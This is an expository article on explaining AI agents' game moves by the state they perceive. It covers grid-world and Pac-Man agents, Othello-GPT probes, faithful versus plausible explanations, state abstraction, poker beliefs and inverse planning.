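# Explaining an agent's move by the game state it perceives: what such explanations show about its reasoning

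## What does it mean to explain a move by the state the agent perceives?

A state explanation accounts for a player's move by what the player took the position to be. Chess commentators often explain moves this way, saying for example that White attacked a pawn because White thought nothing defended it. People explain the moves of artificial agents in the same way in board games, card games, mazes and video games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and uses that feedback to adapt how it acts. Verbs such as "take" and "perceive" mean here that the agent carries some information about the position, and they imply nothing about consciousness. How that information relates to the move is an open question.

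### A move into a wall

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid world. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text. Here the text contained a nine-by-nine map, and the continuation had to end in LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. The agent had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it received the complete map and a note on whether it held the key, wrote out some reasoning and chose a direction. If it tried to move into a wall, it stayed where it was.

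In three of the failures that the team examined closely, the agent chose a direction where the next cell was a wall. The team also asked the model questions about the same map, including whether the neighbouring cell in a given direction was a wall, and in all three cases it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These answers count against the natural explanation that the agent took the cell to be open.

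That is evidence against the natural explanation, but it doesn't refute it. The model answered the questions in a separate run, with the map supplied again, and Okcu and colleagues warn that such a run may bring out information that played no part in the original decision. The model may have misread the map when choosing its move and read it correctly when asked, or it may have located the wall correctly both times and moved into it anyway. Anyone trying to repair the agent would need to know which happened, because improving its map-reading would help only if it had misread the map.

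### From the position to the move

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, built an agent for the video game Pac-Man and split what happens between the position and the move into separate steps. At one end is the true state, the position as the game engine holds it, including anything hidden from the agent. The engine passes on an observation, o, which may be a screenshot, a board in text or a list of past moves. Three steps then lead to the move:

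- z = V(o). Perception turns the observation into an interpretation z, for instance a list of which cells are walls and where the ghosts are.
- m = U(previous m, z, feedback). Memory combines what the agent already held with the new interpretation and with any feedback from its last action.
- a = π(o, m). A decision rule turns the observation and the memory into an action a.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definition of a policy, usually written π, as a function that assigns each state an action or a probability for each possible action. Under this definition, the policy's input is the state itself. An agent given a screenshot has only the observation o and its interpretation of o, so its move can depend on a position that does not exist on the board.

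"Decision rule" here includes the agent's goals, its way of evaluating positions, any search through future moves, and habit. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), a study of agents in a treasure-finding task, traces one recurring movement to a bias towards a position, since the agent made the same movement wherever the treasure was. No description of what that agent perceived would explain where it went.

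In some agents, z and m are ordinary data that a programmer can print out. A neural network has no such variables, so its encoded state is whatever information about the position is carried by its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. V, U and π name jobs that the network does, and there is no reason to expect a separate part for each. The decision rule also receives the observation directly, alongside m, so a network can hold a good summary of the position and still choose its move from the observation without using that summary.

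Errors can enter at any step and persist after their cause is gone. In one Pac-Man game, the agent misread Pac-Man's position by one cell, placing him on a wall. The update rule treated the player's cell as passable, so it changed the wall to floor in memory. The next reading of Pac-Man's position was correct, but the false floor stayed. If the agent had later planned a route through that cell, "it took the wall for floor" would have correctly described m, but not what the agent was reading off the screen at that moment. Wang and colleagues present this as a single example of how an error spreads and do not claim that it made the agent lose.

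Chess commentary by language models shows a similar split. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares in the current position. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided this, but their variations became inconsistent with the board after several moves.

### What the agent is given to see

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) writes a whole chess position on one line of text. It lists the board row by row, from the eighth rank down to the first, using capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. A letter after the board shows which side is to move. For example, "r3r1k1" describes a top rank with a black rook in the left corner, three empty squares, another black rook, an empty square, the black king on g8 and one more empty square.

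*The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies a chess-playing model in a position where a white bishop on e6 gives check and Black can block it by moving a knight from e5 to f7. Under four experimental conditions, the model's output falsely declared checkmate. Under a fifth, the model moved its king from g8 to h8, which is illegal because another white bishop attacks h8. The model may have taken h8 to be safe, which would explain the move, but the rules can't confirm this because they determine only whether the square is safe.

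A chess engine can settle many facts about a position. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark for false statements about a known world, includes questions such as whether a black pawn on c5 has a defender, and an engine computes the answers. In chess, the true state is therefore the easy part to establish.

Agents can still receive the same position in very different forms. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) gives the model the FEN line, a list of the legal moves and a reminder of how the pieces move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the model only the moves played so far, and it has to work out from them where every piece stands. Chess counts as a fully observed game in both cases, since the input determines the position. But a model that works from past moves has far more opportunity to get the position wrong, so an explanation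 such as "it forgot that the bishop had moved" makes sense for that model but hardly for one with the current board in its prompt.

In a partly observed game, an agent can't learn the full state, however carefully it reads what it is shown. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play a simplified poker with three players and twenty ranked cards. Each player holds one private card and sees the betting but not the other cards. The agent can only have a belief about those cards, which is a probability distribution over what they might be. "It folded because it took its opponent to hold a higher card" therefore loosely means "it folded because it gave a high probability to its opponent holding a higher card". The difference matters when the cards are revealed, because the belief may have been right given the betting even if the opponent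 turns out to hold a three.

### Where a claim about the perceived state comes from

One source of evidence about what the agent perceives is its play. An observer who sees the agent repeatedly leave pieces where the opponent can take them might conclude that it misses threats. This inference assumes that the agent's decision rule places value on its pieces, since an agent that saw the threats but didn't value its pieces would play the same moves.

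Another source is the network's activations. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the position from the activations, and call its output the decoded state. The remaining source is the agent's own words. Researchers ask a language model whether the cell is a wall, or read what it wrote before it moved, and call the state it describes the reported state.

Okcu and colleagues used all of these sources for different purposes. They estimated what the agent took the state to be from probes and reports, and inferred from its choices which states it preferred to reach. The sources can disagree, and none is always better. Sobotka and colleagues found that decoded estimates of hidden information, such as an opponent's card, were mostly more accurate than the models' own answers. Okcu and colleagues found the reverse when they tested which neighbouring cells were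 walls, in a small matched set of fifteen decisions. It is hard to assess a statement about what an agent "thought" without knowing which source it is based on.

### Four claims of rising strength

"It moved there because it took the position to be so" can commit a speaker to very different things. From weakest to strongest:

1. Presence: the information is there in the agent.
2. Use: the agent uses the information for some of its moves.
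3. Use on this move: the agent used the information for the move in question.
4. Sufficiency: the perceived state, together with a stated decision rule, accounts for this move over its alternatives.

The example of the agent at the wall shows how each can hold while the next fails. Suppose the chosen cell is to the agent's left, and the information at issue is that a wall blocks it.

Correct answers about the map support the claim that information about walls is present in the agent, at least when it is asked. The agent could have this information without using it to choose moves. Imagine a model that answers every question about the map correctly but always heads straight for the key. It would constantly bump into walls because its information about them would not affect its moves.

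An agent that steers around walls on nearly every step uses the information about them, but on one step it might still go LEFT for an unrelated reason, such as a standing preference for certain answers. The model that Okcu and colleagues studied has such preferences. Before it had written any reasoning, it gave RIGHT an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in RIGHT, but it gave the eventual move only 0.14 in decisions that ended in UP or DOWN. It is unknown whether such a preference caused any of the three wall hits, and the team states that its measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

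The perceived state can also affect a move without being enough to explain it. Suppose there was a wall above the agent as well as to its left. The agent was inclined to go up, registered the walls, dropped UP and went LEFT. The walls affected this move, since without them the agent would have gone up, but they do not explain why it went LEFT rather than RIGHT. If the decision rule was "take the shortest open route to the key", the wall on the left should have ruled out LEFT too.

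A sufficient explanation must give the agent's rule as well as the state it perceives. For example, the agent took the left cell to be open, and it follows the shortest route through cells it takes to be open. If both claims are true and LEFT begins the only such route, they explain the move. The correct answers about the wall cast doubt on the first claim. The second needs separate evidence from the agent's other moves, because almost any perceived state can be made to fit almost any move if one can choose the rule freely.

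The claims also need different evidence. Accurate answers and accurate probes are evidence about whether information about the state is present in the agent. To show that the agent uses this information, researchers have to change something in the input or the activations and see whether the move changes too.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The natural explanation of the wall hit, that the agent took the cell to be open, is attractive because it makes the mistake reasonable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. A state explanation is faithful if the state it names actually produced the move, even if that state is a misreading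 of the board. An accurate description of the board is unfaithful if the move did not depend on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. They also hold that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Nor should faithfulness be measured by comparison with correct answers, since a method of explanation has to work for a model's mistakes as well. In games, a strong player will tend to judge an explanation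 of a move by whether it would be a good reason for the move.

An explanation can also fit a move without showing why the model chose it, because the model could pick the move on other grounds and justify it afterwards. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) collected language models' explanations of their moves in 200 chess endgame puzzles, removed explicit mentions of the move and asked a second model to guess it. In one puzzle, the second model correctly guessed that the first had chosen to move from e5 to e6, but the solution was to move from d5 to e4. Parfenova treats plausible wording, consistency with the move and correctness as separate properties, and regards a successful guess as only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

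Complete faithfulness is probably out of reach. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the process it describes and so must lose something. They ask for an agreed way to measure degrees of faithfulness, which may differ across tasks and inputs, but none exists yet. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. A finding that an explanation of a move is faithful therefore means little unless the reader knows which test the explanation passed.

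## What counts as a correct description of the state?

Suppose White's queen on b3 captures a pawn on b7, and Black's bishop on c8 takes the queen. If White thought c8 was empty, a description of the board with c8 empty explains the capture, even though it is false. The true description, in which the bishop defends the pawn, does not explain it. Correcting the explanation to say that White saw the bishop would make it worse, because it would present a blunder as a deliberate queen sacrifice.

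A description of the state can be correct about the game, if it matches the true state, or about the agent, if it matches what the agent took the state to be when it chose its move. "There is a pawn on b7" is probably correct about both, since White moved there to capture something. "A knight defends the pawn" is correct about neither if Black has no such knight and White never thought there was one.

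Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a definition that brings the two standards together in an equation. Let w be the world, which in a game is the true state. An observation function α turns w into the network's input, the network's early layers f turn that input into activations, and a simple readout g, such as a probe, turns the activations into a description. Separately, a function φ simplifies the world directly. In their example, φ reduces a living room to a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if

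φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

The left side of the equation describes the world, and the right side describes what the network carries. Li and colleagues expect the equation to hold only approximately, because real networks make mistakes. Where the sides differ, the left side still describes the game correctly, but the right side is more likely to describe the agent correctly. If the vacuum cleaner's activations placed it a metre to the left of where it stood and it drove into the sofa, the wrong position would explain the collision, provided that the machine used that position to steer.

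### Black and white, or mine and yours

A description can match the board on every square and still use terms that come naturally to a person but may not suit the agent. The best-known example comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose between two of their own. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves to predict which moves could legally come next, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

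*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes, which add up the activations with fixed weights, were poor at decoding the colour of the disc on each square. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks themselves, did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes and changed the labels. Their probes classified each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. In the network's later layers, accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. (Guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game already gives about 62%.)

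Both vocabularies carry the same information about the board. Every move adds one disc, so unless a player has had to pass, the number of discs shows whose turn it is, and anyone who knows that can translate "mine" into "black" or "white". A linear probe can't make this translation because its weights are fixed, while "mine" means black on one move and white on the next.

"The disc on e3 is white" and "the disc on e3 is the opponent's" can be equally correct about the game, but the second is closer to the form in which the network carries the information. It also gives a better explanation, because "the move was legal because it enclosed the opponent's discs" works on every turn, while "because it enclosed white discs" works only when Black is to move. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They add that "mine" and "yours"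 make sense in hindsight, since Othello is symmetric between the players.

### How much of the board to include

Suppose that in one row of an Othello board, a1 is empty, the opponent has discs on b1 and c1, and the agent has one on d1. The agent may play a1, because that encloses b1 and c1. If the agent wrongly takes the disc on c1 to be its own, a1 is still legal judging by this row, because it now appears to enclose b1 alone. The mistake makes no difference to a network that only has to predict legal moves. It does matter to an agent that chooses moves by how many discs they turn over, because a1 seems to turn over one disc instead of two.

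In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report errors of this harmless kind. They took networks that could already predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. When the output board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

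They then tested this idea with invented tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled examples and looked at how it labelled new lists of moves. Every type of network they tested gave more similar labels to different boards when the legal moves were the same, which would not happen if the networks relied on the full board. This is evidence about how the networks group positions when they learn something new, so it is only indirect evidence about what they used to choose any particular move.

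The theory of state abstraction deals with the same question of detail. An abstraction is a function that puts states into groups and treats every state in a group as the same. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem made up of states, actions, the probabilities of getting from one state to another, and rewards. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five kinds of abstraction, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, later summarised. They differ in what the states in a group must have in common:

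1. the immediate reward of every action and the chances of what follows it
2. the value of every action under every policy, where value means the total reward to be expected
3. the value of every action, assuming the best play afterwards
4. the best action and its value
5. the best action

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the last three with a small grid world in which a state consists of the agent's column and row, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. All three abstractions can drop the counter. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action must keep the column, row and colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can also drop the colour, because changing the colour is never worthwhile. One that preserves only the best action can drop the row as well, because the best action depends on the column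 alone.

An agent can plan with the first four kinds of abstraction and still find a policy that is optimal in the full game, but with the fifth it may not. Two states can share a best action even though one is nearly won and the other nearly lost, and an agent that plans ahead has to know which one it is heading for. How much detail a description needs therefore depends on the agent's decision rule. "The agent was in the left column" may be enough to predict a move by an agent that has already learned what to do in each column, but an agent that searches through future moves must be using more than that.

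To explain an agent that doesn't play optimally, one can use the action it takes instead of the best action. The coarsest description that still predicts every move then groups together all positions where the agent makes the same move. The resulting explanation is empty: the agent went left because it was in a position where it goes left.

The definition by Li and colleagues has two further conditions that help exclude such cases. They call a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function can compute it from the network's output, and "learned" only if no such function can compute it from the input. The first condition rules out a state that merely restates the move. The second rules out a state already given in the input. If the input lists the contents of every square, finding them in the activations shows little about what the network has computed.

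Omitting part of the state is also different from misreading it. An abstraction can drop information about the bishop on c8, but it cannot replace the true board with a false one. An agent that never takes account of c8 would always capture the pawn on b7, whether or not a bishop defended it, while an agent that normally takes account of c8 but misread it once would usually leave a defended pawn alone. Both agents make the same capture in this game, and "it ignored the bishop" could describe either one.

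### When part of the state is hidden

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the board. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, point out that an ideally trained model's belief would therefore put all its probability on a single board, while in poker it would be spread over the cards that the other players might hold. They express the probability of the next token x (the next piece of text, such as a player's action), given the history h, as a sum over the possible hidden states z:

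p(x | h) = Σ p(x | z, h) · p(z | h)

The last factor, p(z | h), is the belief. In the standard theory of decisions under partial observation, the belief is a sufficient statistic: an agent that has it can forget the history behind it and still choose equally well. A belief is therefore the natural way to describe a partly hidden state.

Kuhn poker is a three-card game small enough to work through by hand. Sobotka and colleagues used an enlarged version of it. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each of the two players puts 1 chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Suppose the opponent acts first and bets 1 more chip. The agent holds the queen and can either fold and give up the pot, or call, which means it must put in 1 more chip and the players compare cards. The opponent always bets with a king and bets with a jack one time in three.

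Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the king or the jack. The probability that the opponent has a king and bets is 1/2. The probability that the opponent has a jack and bets is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The total probability of a bet is therefore 2/3, so the correct belief after seeing one is 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 3/4 for the king and 1/4 for the jack.

The pot now holds 3 chips, the first two and the bet. If the agent calls, it wins those 3 chips with probability 1/4 and loses the 1 chip it paid with probability 3/4, so calling has an expected value of 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. Folding is also worth 0, counting from this point, because the agent's first chip is already gone. Two agents could both hold this correct belief, and one could call while the other folded without either making a mistake. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, a player in the agent's seat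 calls a bet one time in three with a queen. If such an agent calls on a particular hand, its belief about the state does not explain why it didn't fold.

If the opponent bets with half of its jacks, the probability that it holds a king and bets is still 1/2, while the probability that it holds a jack and bets is 1/4. After a bet, the agent should therefore believe with probability 2/3 that the opponent holds a king, and calling is worth 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = +1/3 of a chip. Now the belief does favour calling, provided the agent is trying to win chips. The table adds the two extreme cases.

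| How often the opponent bets a jack | Probability of a king after a bet | Value of calling with a queen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | −1 |
| One time in three | 3/4 | 0 |
| Half the time | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Always | 1/2 | +1 |

If the probability of a king is p, calling is worth 3 − 4p, which is positive when p is below 3/4 and negative when it is above. An agent that maximises its chips will call whether it believes p is 2/3 or 1/10. To predict the move, we only need to know whether the agent's belief is above or below 3/4, so the question of how much detail a description should include applies to beliefs as well as boards.

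The two standards can give different results when the agent is wrong about the game. Suppose the opponent bets one jack in three, but the agent thinks the opponent bets half of them. The agent then believes that the probability of a king is 2/3, which is incorrect. "It called because it thought a king had a probability of 2/3" could still be the right explanation of the call.

One way to score a belief against the game is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the belief assigned to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, a belief of 3/4 king scores 0.29 if the opponent has the king and 1.39 if the opponent has the jack. An even belief scores 0.69 either way. Lower is better, so the even belief scores better when the opponent has the jack, although it was the worse belief given the betting. Against the opponent who bets one jack in three, the correct belief averages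 0.56 over many hands, the lowest of any belief, and the even belief averages 0.69. An agent certain of a king gets an infinite loss the first time the opponent has the jack.

Total variation distance compares two distributions, p and q. It adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each possibility and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

The total variation distance between the correct belief and the even one is ½ × (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/4. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possibility in common. Calculating it requires the correct distribution, whereas log loss requires only the revealed card. Measuring the distance to a distribution with all its probability on the revealed card would reward overconfidence, because certainty of a king would average 0.25, lower than the correct belief's average of 0.375.

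Sobotka and colleagues use total variation distance when the correct answer is a distribution, such as when the opponent in a repeated game chooses between two actions with fixed probabilities. For hidden cards they report accuracy, the share of correct guesses. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it gives the same score to a 3/4 belief that a card is a king and a 99/100 belief, because the best guess is a king in both cases.

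All these measures compare a belief with the game, so a good score doesn't show that the agent holds that belief. Sobotka and colleagues train their probes to predict the true hidden variable, and define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can decode when the model chooses its action. They state that this need not be a belief in the sense used in philosophy of mind or cognitive science. The difference could matter for the agent that supposes its opponent bets half of its jacks. When that agent holds a queen and faces a bet, it might estimate a 2/3 chance that the opponent has a king. A probe trained on the revealed cards would still tend towards 3/4, because that is how often the opponent actually has one. An explanation based on the probe would then misstate the agent's belief and make a sensible call look no better than folding.

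### Is there only one correct description?

Several descriptions can fit the same network equally well. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) revisits Othello-GPT and compares ways of decoding its board. Ordinary linear probes have a separate direction in the activations for each combination of a square and a label. With 64 squares and three labels (current player, opponent, empty), that makes 192 directions, and the probes don't specify any connection between them.

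Their alternative has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. From the activations it computes a matrix B, which records which label goes with which square in the current position. The score for label c on square s is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This factorised probe was about 99% accurate, like the linear probes, but had only a little over half as many parameters. Another version, which splits each square into a row and a column, also decoded the board almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues used each description to edit the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board with almost no errors. They tuned the edit strength separately for each test position, which would have helped every method.

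On one view, no description is uniquely correct. Lee and colleagues could recover the linear directions from the parameters of the factorised probe, so choosing between the two is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that carries the square of the distance between them. One could say that the neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, or that it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

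The opposite answer is that two descriptions can fit the moves equally well without being equally correct. Li and colleagues, in defining a world model, mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Suppose one program chooses its moves from a table, another keeps track of the board, and they always make the same move. "It took the centre to be free" predicts both programs' moves equally well, but it can give the cause of the move only in the program that tracks the board. Lee and colleagues suggest that separate linear directions may be projections of a more structured underlying representation. If they are right, the factorised description captures something about the network that a list of 192 directions leaves out.

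Vafa and colleagues note that when an ordinary probe can decode several descriptions of the state from the same activations, its success doesn't show which one the model uses. Their own test depends only on which inputs count as the same state. It therefore can't distinguish a description that uses "black" from one that uses "mine", because both group Othello positions identically, but it can distinguish the full board from the set of legal moves, which group them differently.

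A description used to explain a move seems to be correct or incorrect only in how it groups positions. If two descriptions group positions differently, at least two positions are the same under one description and different under the other, and the agent's behaviour in those positions can count against one of the descriptions. If they group positions identically, the choice of terms doesn't affect which positions lead to which moves, though it matters to a researcher who wants to find or edit the information in the activations.

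Even the right grouping may change during a game. Li and colleagues allow for networks that combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb, and for "local" world models that explain the network in only part of its range. They speculate that a local model is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. "It took the square to be the opponent's" could then correctly explain one of a network's moves but not another, even if the square really was the opponent's both times.

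## What can be inferred about the perceived state from play alone?

An observer who sees only an agent's moves must infer from each move what state the agent thought the game was in. People constantly make this kind of inference about one another, and cognitive scientists have modeled it mathematically.

### Reasoning backwards from a move

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animation of a student looking for lunch. As he leaves his office, the student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides the only other parking place. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he wanted each kind of food and what he had expected to find behind the building. They judged that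 he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed that a Mexican truck was probably behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the animation, so participants can't have just assumed that he wanted whatever he walked towards.

Baker and colleagues model this judgement as inverse planning, which works back from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have produced it. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already built such a framework on a principle of rationality in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. In the 2017 model, the principle is that the agent acts efficiently to get what it wants, given what it believes.

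Let S be the situation, P what the agent sees of it, B₀ and B₁ the agent's beliefs before and after it looks, D its desires and A its action. The observer applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) · Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) · Pr(P | S) · Pr(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the probability the observer gave each combination of beliefs, desires and situation before seeing the action. Pr(P | S) describes what the agent can see from where it stands, so the student can't see through the building. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how the agent revises its beliefs after looking. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the decision rule. Baker and colleagues allow for some carelessness by having the agent choose each action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility. The agent almost always chooses the best action when β is large, and chooses at random when β is zero.

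The model matched people's ratings well in two experiments. A simpler version, in which the agent always knows the true situation, can't represent the student's false belief about the Mexican truck. The experiments tested a theory of how people attribute beliefs, but they couldn't test whether the attributions were true, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no beliefs.

### Two explanations of one left turn

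Suppose an agent in a maze reaches a junction and turns left. It may want a key that it believes is to the left, or it may want to avoid a trap that it believes is to the right. Suppose either state of mind would make it turn left with probability 0.9, while an agent with no preference would turn left half the time.

| Explanation | Probability before the move | Chance of turning left | Probability after the move |
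|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the key is left and wants it | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Believes a trap is right and avoids it | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Has no preference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The left turn is evidence against the agent having no preference. But the key explanation remains twice as probable as the trap explanation, as it was before the move, because the left turn had a probability of 0.9 under both. Watching the agent start afresh and turn left at this junction a hundred more times would not change the ratio.

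A junction with a third path, straight ahead, would help distinguish the two explanations. At the original junction, both make left nine times as likely as right. If the agent is seeking a key on the left, left is also nine times as likely as straight ahead, so it goes left with probability 9/11, or 0.82. If it is only avoiding a trap on the right, it is equally likely to go left or straight ahead, each with probability 9/19, or 0.47. A move to the left would raise the odds in favour of the key from 2 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. A move straight ahead would change the odds to about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the trap.

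Even an observer who knew that the agent wanted the key could not tell from its moves how strongly. Under this decision rule, a 0.9 chance of going left fixes only the product of β and the difference in utility between the paths, at about 2.2. A careful agent that mildly wants the key would therefore behave the same as a careless agent that strongly wants it.

### What if the agent is not rational?

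The third path helps only because the observer assumed a decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such an assumption, an agent's behaviour is compatible with any preferences. They represent a person's preferences as a reward function R, and everything that turns preferences into behaviour, including biases and mistakes, as a planner p. The observer knows the person's policy π, and so can already predict what the person would do in every state. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward function that produce this policy, so that p(R) = π.

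Any reward function R is compatible with the person's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. More observation can't narrow down R, since the observer already knows all of the person's behaviour.

Preferring simpler pairs would not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and they find absurd pairs among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just lists what they do. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and the planner always takes the largest immediate reward. These pairs are simple because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the policy, which every pair must contain. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for any pair we would find reasonable, another of about the same length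 gives the person the opposite preferences. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one can design a language in which any chosen pair is short.

The theorem concerns preferences, but the same construction works for beliefs. For any belief an observer attributes to an agent, there is a decision rule that ignores the belief and makes the observed moves. The reversal also carries over. At the two-way junction, an agent that believes the key is on the left and wants it can behave like one that believes the key is on the right and wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann also count false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour, so a misreading of the board is part of the planner. An observer who wants to separate the misreading from the rest of the planner has to infer one more unknown from the same evidence.

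One reply is that the observer can make assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that the observer needs assumptions that no amount of behaviour can supply. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They also cite earlier researchers who allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. Such inferences can be good, as long as their users remember that they depend on which biases the researchers allowed for.

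An observer of an agent playing a game also has more information than an observer of a person usually has. The rules and the score are public, the engine records the true state, and researchers know exactly what observation the agent received. If that observation did not include the opponent's card, "it folded because it saw the king" is false whatever the agent's decision rule. Researchers can also edit the position and see whether the move changes. They may still not know the agent's goal, even though they know the score, because an agent trained to win points may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with points in training.

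The assumption of rationality is most reasonable for a strong player's good moves. But people mostly want state explanations for bad moves, and those explanations depend most on the assumption, because the observer presumes that the decision rule is sound and attributes the mistake to the perceived state. Armstrong and Mindermann note that allowing for occasional random slips does not solve this, because a mistake that the agent makes repeatedly still misleads the observer. Suppose an agent turns left out of habit, and the observer's list of explanations does not include habit. Each left turn then multiplies the odds of "it believes the key is left" over "it has no preference" by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After ten left turns in ten fresh mazes, the odds have grown by a factor of about 357, and the observer is nearly certain that the agent believes the key is left, although it never had that belief.

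### Explanations built from recorded games

Other researchers generate explanations from a log of games without estimating the agent's beliefs. A model built from a log can describe the game (what each action does to the position) or the policy (what the agent does in each position). A model of the game can't show that an agent misread the game. The survey by Saulières similarly distinguishes surrogate models that imitate an agent's policy from models that make the decision problem itself readable.

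Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain the actions of an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and attack each other. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The team draws a causal graph by hand, which they call an action influence model. Its arrows connect quantities such as the number of supply depots and the number of enemy units destroyed, and each arrow is labelled with the action that produces the effect. They then use regression to estimate the size of each effect from the recorded play.

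If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the program compares the chain of effects from each action. In the worked example, the agent has one depot, and the preferred number in the model is three. The program outputs the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it increases the number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

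This is a model of the game that follows an action forward to its rewards. Its only assumption about the policy is that the agent tries to play optimally. The number of depots comes from the recorded state, so the explanation would be the same if the agent had miscounted them. Madumal and colleagues also used the model to predict the agent's next action by choosing the action whose effect seemed most needed. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time in a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk. The robot's actions are continuous, which the method can't handle accurately.

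They also tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent, and three groups could ask for explanations. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

| Explanation shown | Mean score out of 16 |
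|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People predicted the agent's moves significantly better with the causal explanation than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with one that named the relevant variable (p = 0.034). The causal explanation had no significant effect on trust in the agent. The improvement in prediction looks real, but the explanations may have taught people how this agent chooses, or how StarCraft II works, which helps to predict any competent player. An agent might follow a fixed timetable, building a depot at minute two and barracks at minute four whatever happens. If the timetable is good, "it built a depot because it needed more depots" would still help people predict the agent, although the number of depots played no part in its decision.

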